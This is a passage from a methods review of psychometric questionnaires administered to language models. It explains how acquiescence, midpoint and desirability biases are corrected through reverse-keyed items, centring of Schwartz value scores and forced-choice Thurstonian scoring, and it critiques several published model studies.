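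Agreeableness is an obvious trait to check for this problem in language models. If training makes some models both more agreeable and more inclined to agree with any statement, the trait and the bias will be correlated across models.

### A survey in which the recoding went wrong

All these corrections depend on knowing which answers have been recoded. The Lithuanian employee survey introduced earlier illustrates what can happen otherwise. Its 13 reverse-keyed items are spread unevenly across its four questionnaires. The last column of the table shows how much of a uniform bias remains in an ordinary average of each questionnaire's items after recoding.

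| Questionnaire | Items | Reverse-keyed | Bias remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Attitudes to change | 18 | 5 | 44% |
| Engagement with change | 15 | 8 | −7% |
| Work engagement | 17 | 0 | 100% |

Only the two questionnaires about change can be corrected from their own answers. Using their bias estimate for the other two would be risky, because a model's bias can differ between questionnaires. The work performance questionnaire also uses different labels, from "never" to "always", and a model biased towards agreement may not be biased towards "always".

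Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) were the first to use the survey with language models, in *Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit of 37 models. They compared recoded human answers to the reverse-keyed items with unrecoded answers from the models, an error they corrected in a follow-up study in October 2026.

The average human answer to the item "I usually resist new ideas" was 1.86, or 4.14 after recoding. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini answered 1.97 on average, so it disagreed with the statement about as much as people did. But the original scoring recoded only the human answers, so it compared 1.97 with 4.14 and produced a difference of more than two points. Recoding the model's answer as well gives 4.03.

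The audit also used an unsuitable index of acquiescence, the forward mean minus the raw reverse mean. Under the response model, this difference equals 2 × (trait − midpoint), so the bias cancels out and the index measures the trait instead. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė replaced it with a balanced index, which converts answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averages the forward mean and the raw reverse mean, and subtracts 0.5. On a five-point questionnaire, the result is a quarter of the bias. The table compares the two indices for five imaginary respondents.

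| Respondent | Forward mean | Raw reverse mean | Original index | Balanced index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 5 to everything | 5 | 5 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Answers 1 to everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Answers 3 to everything | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly favours change, no bias | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Favours change, bias of +0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 | +0.125 |

On the original index, a respondent who agrees with everything scores zero, because 5 − 5 = 0. The highest score, 4, goes to someone who strongly favours change and answers every item according to its content.

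Sühr and colleagues' agree bias is calculated almost the same way as the audit's formula, but it subtracts the recoded mean of the reverse-keyed items, which makes it a valid measure of agreement. Because the human answers were already recoded, the audit had in effect calculated agree bias for people, while for the models it had calculated how closely they followed the items' content. The two errors together made the published acquiescence shift of +1.29 for gpt-5.4-mini the difference between these two quantities.

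On the balanced index, gpt-5.4-mini leans towards agreement by only 0.21 standard deviations of the human scores. The earlier figure of +1.29 did not measure agreement, so the fall to +0.21 does not show how much bias a correction removed. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė applied the original index to raw answers from both people and gpt-5.4-mini, it was 2.00 for people and 1.51 for the model, which reversed the direction of the difference.

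### What the revised scoring changed

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė score each model's resemblance to the human sample from 0 to 1. The score covers the distribution of answers, the correlations between items, reliability, differences between demographic groups, and an indirect effect of attitudes on performance through work engagement. Recoding raised this score for all 36 models they rescored, by a median of 0.093. The similarity of the correlations improved most, by a median of 0.37, because before recoding the 13 items had correlated with the other 55 in the wrong direction.

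The ranking changed because some models gained more than others. The score of gpt-5.4-mini rose from 0.714 to 0.743, but its rank fell from first of 37 models to tenth of 36. MiniMax M3 now leads with 0.813.

Correct scoring did not improve every result. It made the indirect effect less similar to the human one for 30 of the 36 models. The researchers also used gpt-5.4-mini's answers to fit an equation that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on people. Recoding lowered the equation's R² from −0.62 to −1.79, where zero means it predicts no better than guessing the average and a negative value means it predicts worse. Attitudes and performance correlate at 0.75 in the model's answers, compared with 0.37 in people. The unrecoded items had probably hidden part of this exaggerated relationship by adding contradictory answers to the attitude score.

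Recoding alone does not remove response bias, so these figures still include any that the models have. For the 47 text-generating models in the follow-up study, the median shift on the balanced index was also only +0.21. But the median model differed more from people on each half of the index, scoring 1.20 standard deviations below them on forward-keyed items and 1.40 above them on reverse-keyed items. These shifts nearly cancel when the halves are combined.

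Under the response model, this pattern would indicate a less favourable attitude to change and hardly any acquiescence bias. Another explanation is that the language models tend to give neutral answers. The median model chose the midpoint for 38% of its answers, compared with 21% for people. Because the people in this survey tended to favour change, moving answers towards the midpoint lowers the forward mean and raises the raw reverse mean. Balanced keying cannot correct this, because a preference for the midpoint produces the same pattern as a moderate attitude.

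Misreading items can also produce a difference between the two halves. The follow-up study included 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each answer option instead of text. One, Microsoft-Decision-1, was 0.85 standard deviations below people on forward-keyed items but 6.20 above them on reverse-keyed ones. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, two points above the human average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that it answers most negated statements as if they were worded positively. The balanced index gives it a shift of +2.68, but subtracting this as acquiescence would be a mistake because the bias differs between the two kinds of item.

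They recommend checking how both sets of answers are coded before comparing them, and note that a single item with a predictable answer can reveal a mismatch, as the item about resisting new ideas would have done here.

### The cost of reverse-keyed items in people

Reverse-keyed items also have disadvantages. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* reports that scales containing them often have lower internal consistency and extra factors. Inattention is one explanation, and poor reading ability is another. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites a study in which up to 53% of pupils in grades 3 to 5 misunderstood negatively worded items.

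Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, compared 700 people's answers to similar items in a 20-item fatigue questionnaire in which half the items are reverse-worded. They found no evidence that the reverse-worded items prevented response bias.

Their test, however, concerns preventing acquiescence, not correcting for it. A respondent may agree with everything on a balanced questionnaire just as readily as on any other, but the reverse-keyed items let the researcher measure that tendency and remove it from the score.

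According to *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, a 2012 review by Weijters and Baumgartner favours reversed items because they help to control acquiescence, interrupt careless answering and cover more of the trait. But the review advises against items that merely negate another item. Following this advice, the Rasch study recommends dropping "My life has no clear purpose", which is little more than the negation of "My life has a clear sense of purpose". This was the only reverse-keyed item on a five-item scale, so the remaining four items could no longer reveal acquiescence. Replacing it with a true opposite would have followed the same advice and kept a reverse-keyed item on the scale.

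Primi and colleagues point out that part of the apparent reliability of one-directional scales comes from acquiescence, so the lower internal consistency of mixed scales is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

The ten-item example, with a trait variance of 0.40, a bias variance of 0.05 and a noise variance of 0.55, shows the size of the effect:

| | Ten forward-keyed items | Five of each kind |
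|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Share of the score's variance due to the trait | 79% | 88% |

The balanced scale has the lower alpha but is the better measure of the trait.

Part of the loss in real questionnaires may still come from confusion or from items that aren't true opposites. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from outside the questionnaire. The school results in Primi and colleagues' study provide some, but they may exaggerate the advantage of reverse-keyed items. People who agree readily tend to do slightly worse on cognitive tests, and a scale with only reverse-keyed items gives them low scores, so their acquiescence itself helps the scale predict achievement. Corrected scores therefore allow a fairer comparison than scales with only one kind of item.

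### Reversing the labels instead of the statements

Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the answer scale for only half the items, without changing their wording. A 5 would mean "strongly agree" for one half and "strongly disagree" for the other. This would avoid negations and the work of writing opposite statements. Nobody has tested the idea yet.

Whether the proposal works depends on the source of the bias. As in the previous section, let a be a preference for agreement and s a preference for high numbers. After converting all answers so that 5 means "strongly agree", the average on a scale of forward-keyed items is:

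½ × (trait + a + s) + ½ × (trait + a − s) = trait + a

Reversing the labels would correct for a model's preference for high numbers, such as 5, or for the last option. It would not correct for acquiescence, because an acquiescent model would still prefer the labels that express agreement.

Combining label reversal with reverse-keyed items would separate all three quantities. The table shows the average answers of a model with a trait of 3.5, a preference for agreement of +0.2 and a preference for high numbers of +0.4. Answers are expressed as agreement and are not recoded for the item's keying.

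| | 5 means "strongly agree" | 5 means "strongly disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Reverse-keyed items | 3.1 | 2.3 |

The row averages are 3.7 and 2.7. Half their difference is 0.5, which added to the midpoint of 3 puts the trait at 3.5. The column averages are 3.6 and 2.8, and half their difference, +0.4, is the preference for high numbers. The average of all four cells is 3.2, which is 0.2 above the midpoint, so the preference for agreement is +0.2.

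This design works better with language models than with people, who may not notice when the labels are reversed halfway through a questionnaire. A model can answer each item in a new conversation, so the label order of earlier items can't affect its answer. It can also answer the same item under both orders without seeing its first answer, so researchers don't need to divide the items into halves.

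The main risk is that a model ignores the reversed labels and still treats 5 as agreement. Its converted answers to the reversed half would then contradict its answers to the other half, and on a scale of forward-keyed items its score would move to the midpoint. Items with obvious answers, such as "Paris is in France", could again serve as a check, because a model that gets them wrong with reversed labels is unlikely to use those labels correctly on personality items.

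### Limits of the correction

Removing acquiescence bias does not add information about the trait. Suppose the trait variance across a panel of models is 0.01, and the noise variance is 0.55 per item on a balanced ten-item scale. The bias cancels, leaving a score variance of 0.01 + 0.55/10 = 0.065. The trait accounts for about 15% of this, so most of the differences between the corrected scores are noise. More items would reduce the noise but would not increase the trait differences between models. We would expect models like these to show the near-zero consistency that Meyer and colleagues found on balanced instruments.

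The corrections also do not remove socially desirable responding, for the reasons given in the previous section. If a developer's training has taught a model to describe itself as calm and hard-working, the model will score that way on a balanced scale, whether or not it behaves accordingly.

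## Ipsatization of value questionnaires

Balanced keying and the half-difference estimator both need reverse-keyed items, which the standard value questionnaires lack. Researchers who use these questionnaires rely on ipsatization, usually called centring, which subtracts a respondent's average answer from each of their scores. The centred scores show whether someone values kindness above power, but not how much they value either.

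### Schwartz's circle and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as broad goals that guide people's choices across many situations. His 1992 theory has ten, which form a circle in this order: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people one is close to), tradition, conformity and security, which is next to power. Neighbouring values serve compatible motives, so someone who prizes independence (self-direction) tends to enjoy novelty (stimulation) too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as independence does with conformity. A later version divides the circle into 19 values.

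The circle has two main oppositions. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) lies opposite conservation (tradition, conformity and security).

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures these values with short descriptions of a person, such as "It is important to him to form his views independently". Respondents rate how much the person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Schwartz lists three versions in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*: the PVQ40, the PVQ21 and the revised PVQ-RR, which has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values.

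GESIS, a German social science institute, publishes scoring instructions for the 21-item version. The instructions assign each item to one value and recommend inverting the answers so that a higher number means greater importance. All items are inverted, so none is reverse-keyed relative to the others. The instructions also recommend centring when researchers compare value priorities or relate them to other variables, to correct for differences in how people use the scale. The manual for the 57-item version, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not.

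### What centring removes

All PVQ items point in the same direction, so the response model is simpler here than for a personality scale:

score on a value = importance of that value + bias + noise

The respondent's average over all the values is their average importance plus the bias, with a little noise. Subtracting it gives:

centred score = importance of that value − average importance + noise

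Ipsatization removes the bias completely, whatever its size or direction, if the bias is the same for every value and no answer has reached the end of the scale. But it also removes the average importance that the respondent gives to the values. The table shows two imaginary models, with the questionnaire reduced to four values.

| | Model A, raw | Model B, raw | Model A, centred | Model B, centred |
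|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Power | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Model A describes itself as at least somewhat like all four people, and Model B as at most a little like any of them. After centring, their scores are identical. The models may have the same values and differ only in response bias, or Model A may hold all four values more strongly. We cannot tell which from their answers.

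This problem does not arise on a balanced personality questionnaire, because a respondent's average raw answer there reflects only the midpoint and the bias. The average on the PVQ also reflects how important the values really are to the respondent.

Schwartz discards the average because, he argues, behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so a questionnaire should measure their relative importance. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, questioned whether the average is only an artefact. In a European survey of 54,673 adults, people with higher average ratings were more likely to feel positive about themselves (a correlation of 0.24) and to have a sense of direction in life (0.22). Borg and Bardi suggest that such people are more guided by values in general. Centring weakened the link between self-direction and a sense of direction,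 from 0.23 to 0.11.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the well-being questions also used rating scales, and respondents who tend to agree would rate both their values and their optimism highly. The correlation was smaller for questions in a different format (0.17 for how often people had felt energetic and 0.14 for their general health), but these questions also differ in content.

### How centring changes correlations

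Centred scores always add up to zero, so a respondent cannot be above their own average on everything. This forces some of the scores to correlate negatively. Suppose there are k values, each with a centred score of variance V, and r is the average correlation between pairs. The variance of the total is then:

k × V + k × (k − 1) × r × V

But the total is zero for every respondent, so its variance is zero too. Solving for r gives:

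r = −1 ÷ (k − 1)

After centring, the average correlation is −0.11 between ten values and −0.06 between nineteen for any set of answers, including random ones, as long as the variances are equal. A negative average correlation between centred values is therefore not evidence that the values conflict.

For respondents who answer at random, the effect is small and uniform, because every pair of values gets this same slightly negative correlation. It is much larger when the raw scores share a common component. In the European survey, the raw correlations between the ten values ran from −0.04 to 0.57 and averaged 0.27. Let g be the average of the whole correlation matrix, including the 1s for each value's correlation with itself. If all values have the same variance and the same average correlation with the others, then:

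centred correlation = (raw correlation − g) ÷ (1 − g)

Here g is (1 + 9 × 0.27) ÷ 10, or about 0.34.

| Raw correlation | Correlation after centring |
|---|---|
| 0.57 | +0.35 |
| 0.27 | −0.11 |
| 0 | −0.52 |
| −0.04 | −0.58 |

Two values that are unrelated in the raw ratings look strongly opposed after centring. If the common component is response bias, centring has revealed a real conflict that the bias was hiding, but if it is a real difference in how much people care about values, centring has created the conflict. Language models probably have more response bias than people, which is a reason to centre their ratings. However, Meyer and colleagues established this with questionnaires that contain reverse-keyed items, and the PVQ has none, so researchers cannot check it in a PVQ study.

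The fixed sum also means that any one centred score can be calculated from the others, so an analyst cannot put all of them into one regression. *Religiosity Decline in Europe* used raw scores because it had to include every value dimension in a single model. The same constraint affects some scores from forced-choice questionnaires.

### Six models and nineteen values

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models reproduce the human value structure. The researchers gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, all now several generations old. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and saw all 57 items at once. The human data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

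The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four asked the model to answer as someone in particular:

- a title and surname, such as Ms. followed by a name from one of five ethnic groups
- an age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a short persona that the model had written itself
- a "value anchor", a phrase expressing one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws"

To rank the values, Rozen and colleagues centred the scores within each conversation, averaged them and compared the resulting ranking with the human one. The rank correlation exceeded 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, but was very low for GPT-4 with the basic prompt. Benevolence tended to rank near the top and power at the bottom, as in people.

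Centring did not affect this result because, averaged over conversations, it subtracts the same number from all 19 values and leaves their order unchanged. A uniform response bias therefore does not threaten the ranking, but social desirability does, because centring removes only the part of its effect that all values share. If caring for others sounds better than controlling them, a model that gives socially desirable answers will still rate benevolence above power. GPT-4's centred score for power over people was −2.82 with names at temperature 0, compared with −1.40 in the human data. A rank correlation does not reflect this exaggeration, because power ranks last in both.

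Centring also cannot restore differences that are missing from a model's answers. When prompted with names at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4 had the same centred score, 0.65, on six different values, probably because it gave nearly all the items for those values the same answer.

The more demanding test compared the circle of values in models and humans. Rozen and colleagues calculated the correlations between the 19 values across the 300 runs and used multidimensional scaling, which places highly correlated values close together on a plane. They then moved and rotated each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible (Procrustes analysis) and added up the squared distances that remained, so zero would be a perfect match. The table summarises this misfit across the models and temperatures.

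| Prompt | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value anchor | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Generated persona | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Name | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Demographic description | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Basic | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

In nearly every case, the models reproduced the human circle best with the value anchors. The exceptions were at a temperature of 0.7, where Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic descriptions (0.15, compared with 0.17) and GPT-4 did equally well with its own personas. With the basic prompt, a model either barely varied between runs or gave inconsistent answers to items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that language models without a persona are not individuals with a coherent set of priorities.

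They do not state whether they centred the scores before calculating these correlations, but it probably matters little. A bias that is independent of the values adds the same amount to every covariance, which raises all the correlations without changing which pairs of values are closest. Borg and Bardi found the circle in all six of their human samples with both raw and centred ratings, although centring moved the values nearer to a perfect circle.

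### What random answers would look like

A misfit of 0.10 or 0.92 is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce, and Rozen and colleagues give no such baseline. We can estimate one. Suppose the analysis scales both maps to a total size of 1 and may shift, rotate, reflect and resize one to fit the other. The published values, all below 1, are consistent with this common version. If the human map is roughly circular and a model's n points are in random positions, the expected misfit is:

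1 − 1.5 ÷ (n − 1)

For 19 values this is about 0.92, and only about one random map in twenty would score below 0.80. Five of the eleven results for the basic prompt are 0.80 or higher, so those five look much like random answers. All the results for value anchors are far below 0.80.

Centring alone could not have produced those results. If the answers were random, centring would give every pair of values an expected correlation of −0.06, so benevolence would be no more likely to land next to universalism than next to any other value. With 300 runs, sampling error would scatter the correlations between roughly −0.17 and +0.06. Multidimensional scaling might still arrange the values in a ring, because 19 points cannot all be the same distance apart on a plane. The evidence for Schwartz's theory is therefore the order of the values around the circle, not the circular shape.

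A simulation would be more reliable than this estimate. Researchers could shuffle each run's 57 answers among the items and repeat the whole analysis many times. Shuffling within a run preserves the model's average answer, and so its response bias, but removes any relation between the answers and the values the items measure.

### Whether the anchors supply the answer

The anchors come from another questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, so the prompts name the same values that the PVQ-RR measures. The prompts might therefore already contain the theory's circle of values. To examine this, Rozen and colleagues averaged the scores by each value's distance from the anchor. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high and the values on the opposite side lowest. In most models, the scores followed a sine wave around the circle.

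Two simple models of the anchor's effect show why this matters. In the first, the anchor raises only the score for its own value. In the second, it changes each value's score in proportion to the cosine of the angle between that value and the anchor, so the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. The table gives the correlations across 19 evenly spaced anchors.

| | Neighbouring values | Opposite values | Average of all pairs |
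|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, centred | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Only the anchored value rises | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Scores follow a cosine | +0.95 | −0.99 | −0.06 |

The average is the same in all three rows, so only the pattern is informative. To produce a circle, a model has to both follow the anchor and infer that someone who cares about obeying all rules probably values tradition and is less interested in an exciting life.

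That is evidence of knowledge about how people's values fit together, which a model could have learned from ordinary text or from descriptions of Schwartz's theory. Almost all the variation comes from the instructions, so the result isn't evidence that the model has such values itself. The names are a more independent test because they don't refer to values. The Gemma 2 models had a misfit of 0.12 to 0.23 with them, so an anchor isn't always necessary, but Gemini Pro's misfit was 0.57 to 0.71.

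### A comparison of raw scores

Some studies of language models still report uncentred scores. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) compares the average ratings that Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 gave on the 40-item PVQ, using the original 1 to 6 scale. ChatGPT had the highest ratings in all four groups of values, and DeepSeek had the lowest in most. A uniform difference in response bias would produce the same pattern, so these averages do not show that ChatGPT holds any value more strongly than the other two models do.

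The accompanying regression is less vulnerable to a uniform bias because it includes a term for each model's overall level, which absorbs the bias much as centring would. After this adjustment, DeepSeek still rated self-enhancement lower than the other models did, with an estimate of −2.08. The 95% interval is very wide, from −5.28 to −0.10.

Segerer relates this result to the collectivist culture reflected in Chinese training data but also considers another explanation. When DeepSeek explained its low ratings, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. A model that denies having ambitions will rate items about success lower than items about caring for nature. Centring would not remove this tendency because it affects some values more than others, so it would appear in the scores as a low priority for self-enhancement.

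### Ranking instead of rating

Another approach is to make respondents rank the statements, so they cannot rate everything highly. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used a Q-sort, in which respondents sort statements into columns of fixed size. They wrote 140 moral statements, such as "Kindness to others is a more important moral quality than toughness or competitiveness". The columns ran from −4 to +4 and held 8, 12, 16, 20, 28, 20, 16, 12 and 8 statements.

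Thirty-five people sorted the statements into columns by hand. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families ranked all the statements, and software divided each ranking into the same columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, for 240 sorts in total.

The researchers then ran a factor analysis that grouped people who had sorted the items similarly, rather than items with similar answers. It produced three viewpoints, which they named Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). The viewpoints hardly changed when they left out one person at a time.

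The names fit the sorts poorly. The lowest column of Empathic Protection includes the statement that a society tolerating widespread homelessness and hunger is failing morally, and the lowest column of Liberty & Accountability includes the statement against tight government control of information. The fixed distribution may be partly responsible, because twenty statements had to go into the columns labelled "clearly wrong" and "extremely unacceptable", although few of the 140 are statements that most people would reject.

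For each model, Zheng and colleagues mapped the statements based on how its ten rankings varied, then compared this map with one based on the three human viewpoints. The highest correlation after rotation was 0.37, for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the correlations for the two Gemini 2.5 models were below 0.10. The researchers interpret these figures as evidence that models and people organise their values differently.

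But the human map reflects disagreement between people, whereas a model's map reflects random variation between repeated runs. A model with firm, human-like priorities would give nearly the same ranking every time, leaving almost no variation to map. Five of the 24 conditions had too little variation for the calculation. Comparing a model's average ranking with the closest human viewpoint is more direct. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest 0.33, so the resemblance was weak by this measure too.

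Ranking removes a uniform response bias because every respondent's ranks have the same average and spread. Like centring, it also removes any real difference in how strongly respondents endorse the statements overall. It also equalises the spread of their answers, which centring does not do. A model's ranking can still depend on factors unrelated to the statements' content, such as their position in the list.

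The statements are grouped by theme, with care for others at the start and the environment near the end, and the researchers do not report shuffling them. If a model returned the list in its original order, the 18 statements about caring for people close to us would have an average column score of +1.9, and all five about protecting nature would be at −3. The model would appear to have strong and odd moral priorities. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave the same ranking in all ten runs, even at a temperature of 0.7. Copying the list would explain this, but only the rankings could confirm it.

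The wording of the prompt also affected the result. At temperature 0, GPT-5.1's repeated rankings correlated at 0.48 on average, so averages of three rankings should correlate at about 0.74 between paraphrases if paraphrasing made no difference. The actual correlation was 0.10, or 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

The study also cannot test Schwartz's circle, because its statements cover the values too unevenly. Forty-two are about universal concern for others, two are about power over people, and none are about stimulation, humility or control of resources. Repeating the sort with a more even set of statements, in a new random order for each run, would show how much of each model's ranking depends on the content of the statements.

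## Forced-choice questionnaires

A forced-choice questionnaire asks respondents to compare statements instead of rating each one alone. It might show "Pay attention to details" beside "Enjoy thinking about things" and ask which describes the respondent more accurately. Psychologists use the format mainly in settings where people have a reason to look good, such as job applications. Like the value-sorting task in the previous section, it prevents a respondent from endorsing everything. Unlike that task, it presents only two or three statements at a time, so the researcher can group statements that are equally flattering.

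### What a comparison cancels

In the response model, agreement with a statement depends on the trait, the response bias, the statement's appeal and noise. A choice between two statements depends only on which of them attracts more agreement. If "level" means the trait minus the midpoint, subtracting one agreement from the other gives:

preference for statement 1 = key₁ × level₁ − key₂ × level₂ + (appeal₁ − appeal₂) × d + noise

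Acquiescence bias cancels because it adds the same amount to both statements. This holds for any mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements, so forced choice can cancel a uniform tendency to agree even in a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items. The desirability term, where d is the strength of the tendency to give desirable answers, cancels only if the two statements are equally desirable.

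A preference for the left or right option remains. Let s be the preference for the right-hand option and D the respondent's real preference for statement 1. The total pull towards the right is:

- statement 1 on the right: s + D
- statement 1 on the left: s − D

Showing each pair in both orders (counterbalancing) separates D from s, because half the difference between the pulls in the two orders is D and half their sum is s. A model with s = 0.5 and D = 0.2 has a pull of 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, so it chooses the right-hand option both times. If the researcher always puts the conscientiousness statement on the right, this model will appear conscientious, much as a model with a preferred label can appear risk-seeking.

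### Counting choices

The simplest way to score a forced-choice test is to give a trait one point each time the respondent chooses its statement. Suppose a test has three pairs of forward-keyed statements, one for each two-trait combination of agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion, and two imaginary models always choose the statement that describes them better.

| | Model A, true trait | Model A, points | Model B, true trait | Model B, points |
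|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Conscientiousness | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Extraversion | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The models get identical scores, although Model A is two points higher on every trait. Model A's extraversion equals Model B's agreeableness, but Model A scores 0 on extraversion and Model B scores 2 on agreeableness. Such scores are ipsative, which means that the total is the same for every respondent, so a trait can gain a point only if another loses one. As with centred value scores, the fixed total also forces some traits to correlate negatively.

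Kreitchmann, Abad and colleagues (2019) point out in *Controlling for Response Biases in Self-Report Scales* that this problem comes from the scoring method and the respondent's task, not from forced choice itself, so a different scoring method can reduce it.

### Thurstonian item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that relate the probability of each answer to the respondent's underlying traits. The Thurstonian version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assumes that each statement has a utility for the respondent, meaning how strongly it appeals to them as a self-description. The respondent chooses the statement with the higher utility. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, write the utility of a statement as:

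utility = μ + λ × θ + error

The probability of choosing statement 1 over statement 2 is then:

P(1 over 2) = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂ + λ₁ × θ₁ − λ₂ × θ₂) ÷ √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²)]

The symbols have these meanings, with the subscripts 1 and 2 referring to the two statements:

- μ is the statement's average utility across respondents.
- θ is the respondent's level on the trait that the statement measures, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across respondents.
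- λ is the statement's loading on that trait, positive for a forward-keyed statement and negative for a reverse-keyed one.
- ψ² is the variance of the error, the part of the utility that the trait does not explain.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the number in brackets into a probability between 0 and 1.

The software estimates the properties of the statements from many respondents' choices, then finds the trait levels that best explain each respondent's own choices. The formula does not require a respondent's levels to add up to a fixed total. However, the software can estimate how high the traits are overall only if the choices contain information about this, which depends on how the statements are keyed.

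Suppose two statements have equal average utilities, loadings of 0.8 in magnitude and error variances of 0.36. The table gives the probability of choosing statement 1 for three respondents.

| Level on trait 1 | Level on trait 2 | Both statements forward-keyed | Statement 2 reverse-keyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

When both statements are forward-keyed, the choice depends on the difference between the two trait levels, which is 1 for all three respondents. They therefore have the same probability of choosing statement 1, and adding more such pairs would not reveal that one of them is high on both traits and another is not. When statement 2 is reverse-keyed, λ₂ is negative and the choice depends on the sum of the levels, which distinguishes the respondents.

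Mixed pairs, which combine a positively keyed item with a reverse-keyed one, help researchers estimate the absolute level of the traits, but they usually undo the protection against desirable answers. Given "Make plans and stick to them" and "Keep others at a distance", anyone who wants to make a good impression will choose the first. Schulte and colleagues call pairs with the same keying a necessary condition for resisting faking.

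Pairs with the same keying carry a little information about absolute levels if their loadings differ. But in simulations by Schulte and colleagues, scores from such pairs remained partly ipsative even when the questionnaire measured 30 traits. They also describe an earlier simulation in which questionnaires with five or fewer traits and only same-keyed pairs never reached satisfactory precision under realistic conditions. This matters for the Big Five, which has five traits. *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models* also reports from previous simulations that trait estimates are reliable only when forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements appear in the same block.

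### Thirty pairs matched for desirability

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether forced choice makes it harder for language models to present a flattering profile. They started from 98 public-domain Big Five statements. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated every statement 30 times for how desirable the characteristic would be in an adult, from 1 ("very undesirable") to 9 ("very desirable").

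An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs in which the statements measured different traits but had almost the same desirability. Each trait appeared in 12 pairs, and each of the ten combinations of traits in three. The statements in a pair differed in desirability by 0.03 points on average and by 0.18 at most. For example, the program paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure" (both rated 9.00), and "Worry about things" (2.70) with "Have difficulty understanding abstract ideas" (2.63).

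The same 60 statements formed a rating questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice version, the models also answered from 1 to 7, but 1 meant that the left statement was much more accurate, 7 that the right one was, and 4 that they were about the same. This is a graded comparison, so the researchers modified the Thurstonian formula:

P(answer of at least k) = logistic[(utility of right − utility of left) ÷ √2 − threshold for k]

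Here k is one of the answers from 2 to 7, and each pair has its own six thresholds. The logistic function, like Φ, converts a number into a probability. For the ratings, the researchers used the related graded response model, which treats each statement separately.

The respondents were three models each from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, all of which now have successors. Each model played 50 fictional people whose Big Five levels the researchers had drawn at random, with correlations between traits like those in human populations. A persona prompt described these levels with adjectives and modifiers such as "extremely" or "a bit". Each persona completed both questionnaires twice, once with instructions to present itself as it really was (honest) and once with instructions to make a really good impression (fake-good).

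The main result is the change in each trait between the honest and fake-good conditions, which the researchers express as a standardised shift:

standardised shift = average change across personas ÷ standard deviation of the changes

They reverse the sign for neuroticism, so a positive shift always means a more desirable profile. Nine models and five traits give 45 shifts for each format. On the rating scale, all 45 were positive and consistently large. Under forced choice, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero, although some models still moved noticeably in the desirable direction.

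Okada and colleagues treat a shift of up to 0.2 as negligible, a shift between 0.2 and 0.5 as possibly acceptable, and a larger shift as a reason to avoid the measure. Most models' shifts, averaged over the five traits, were above 0.5 with ratings and below 0.5 with forced choice.

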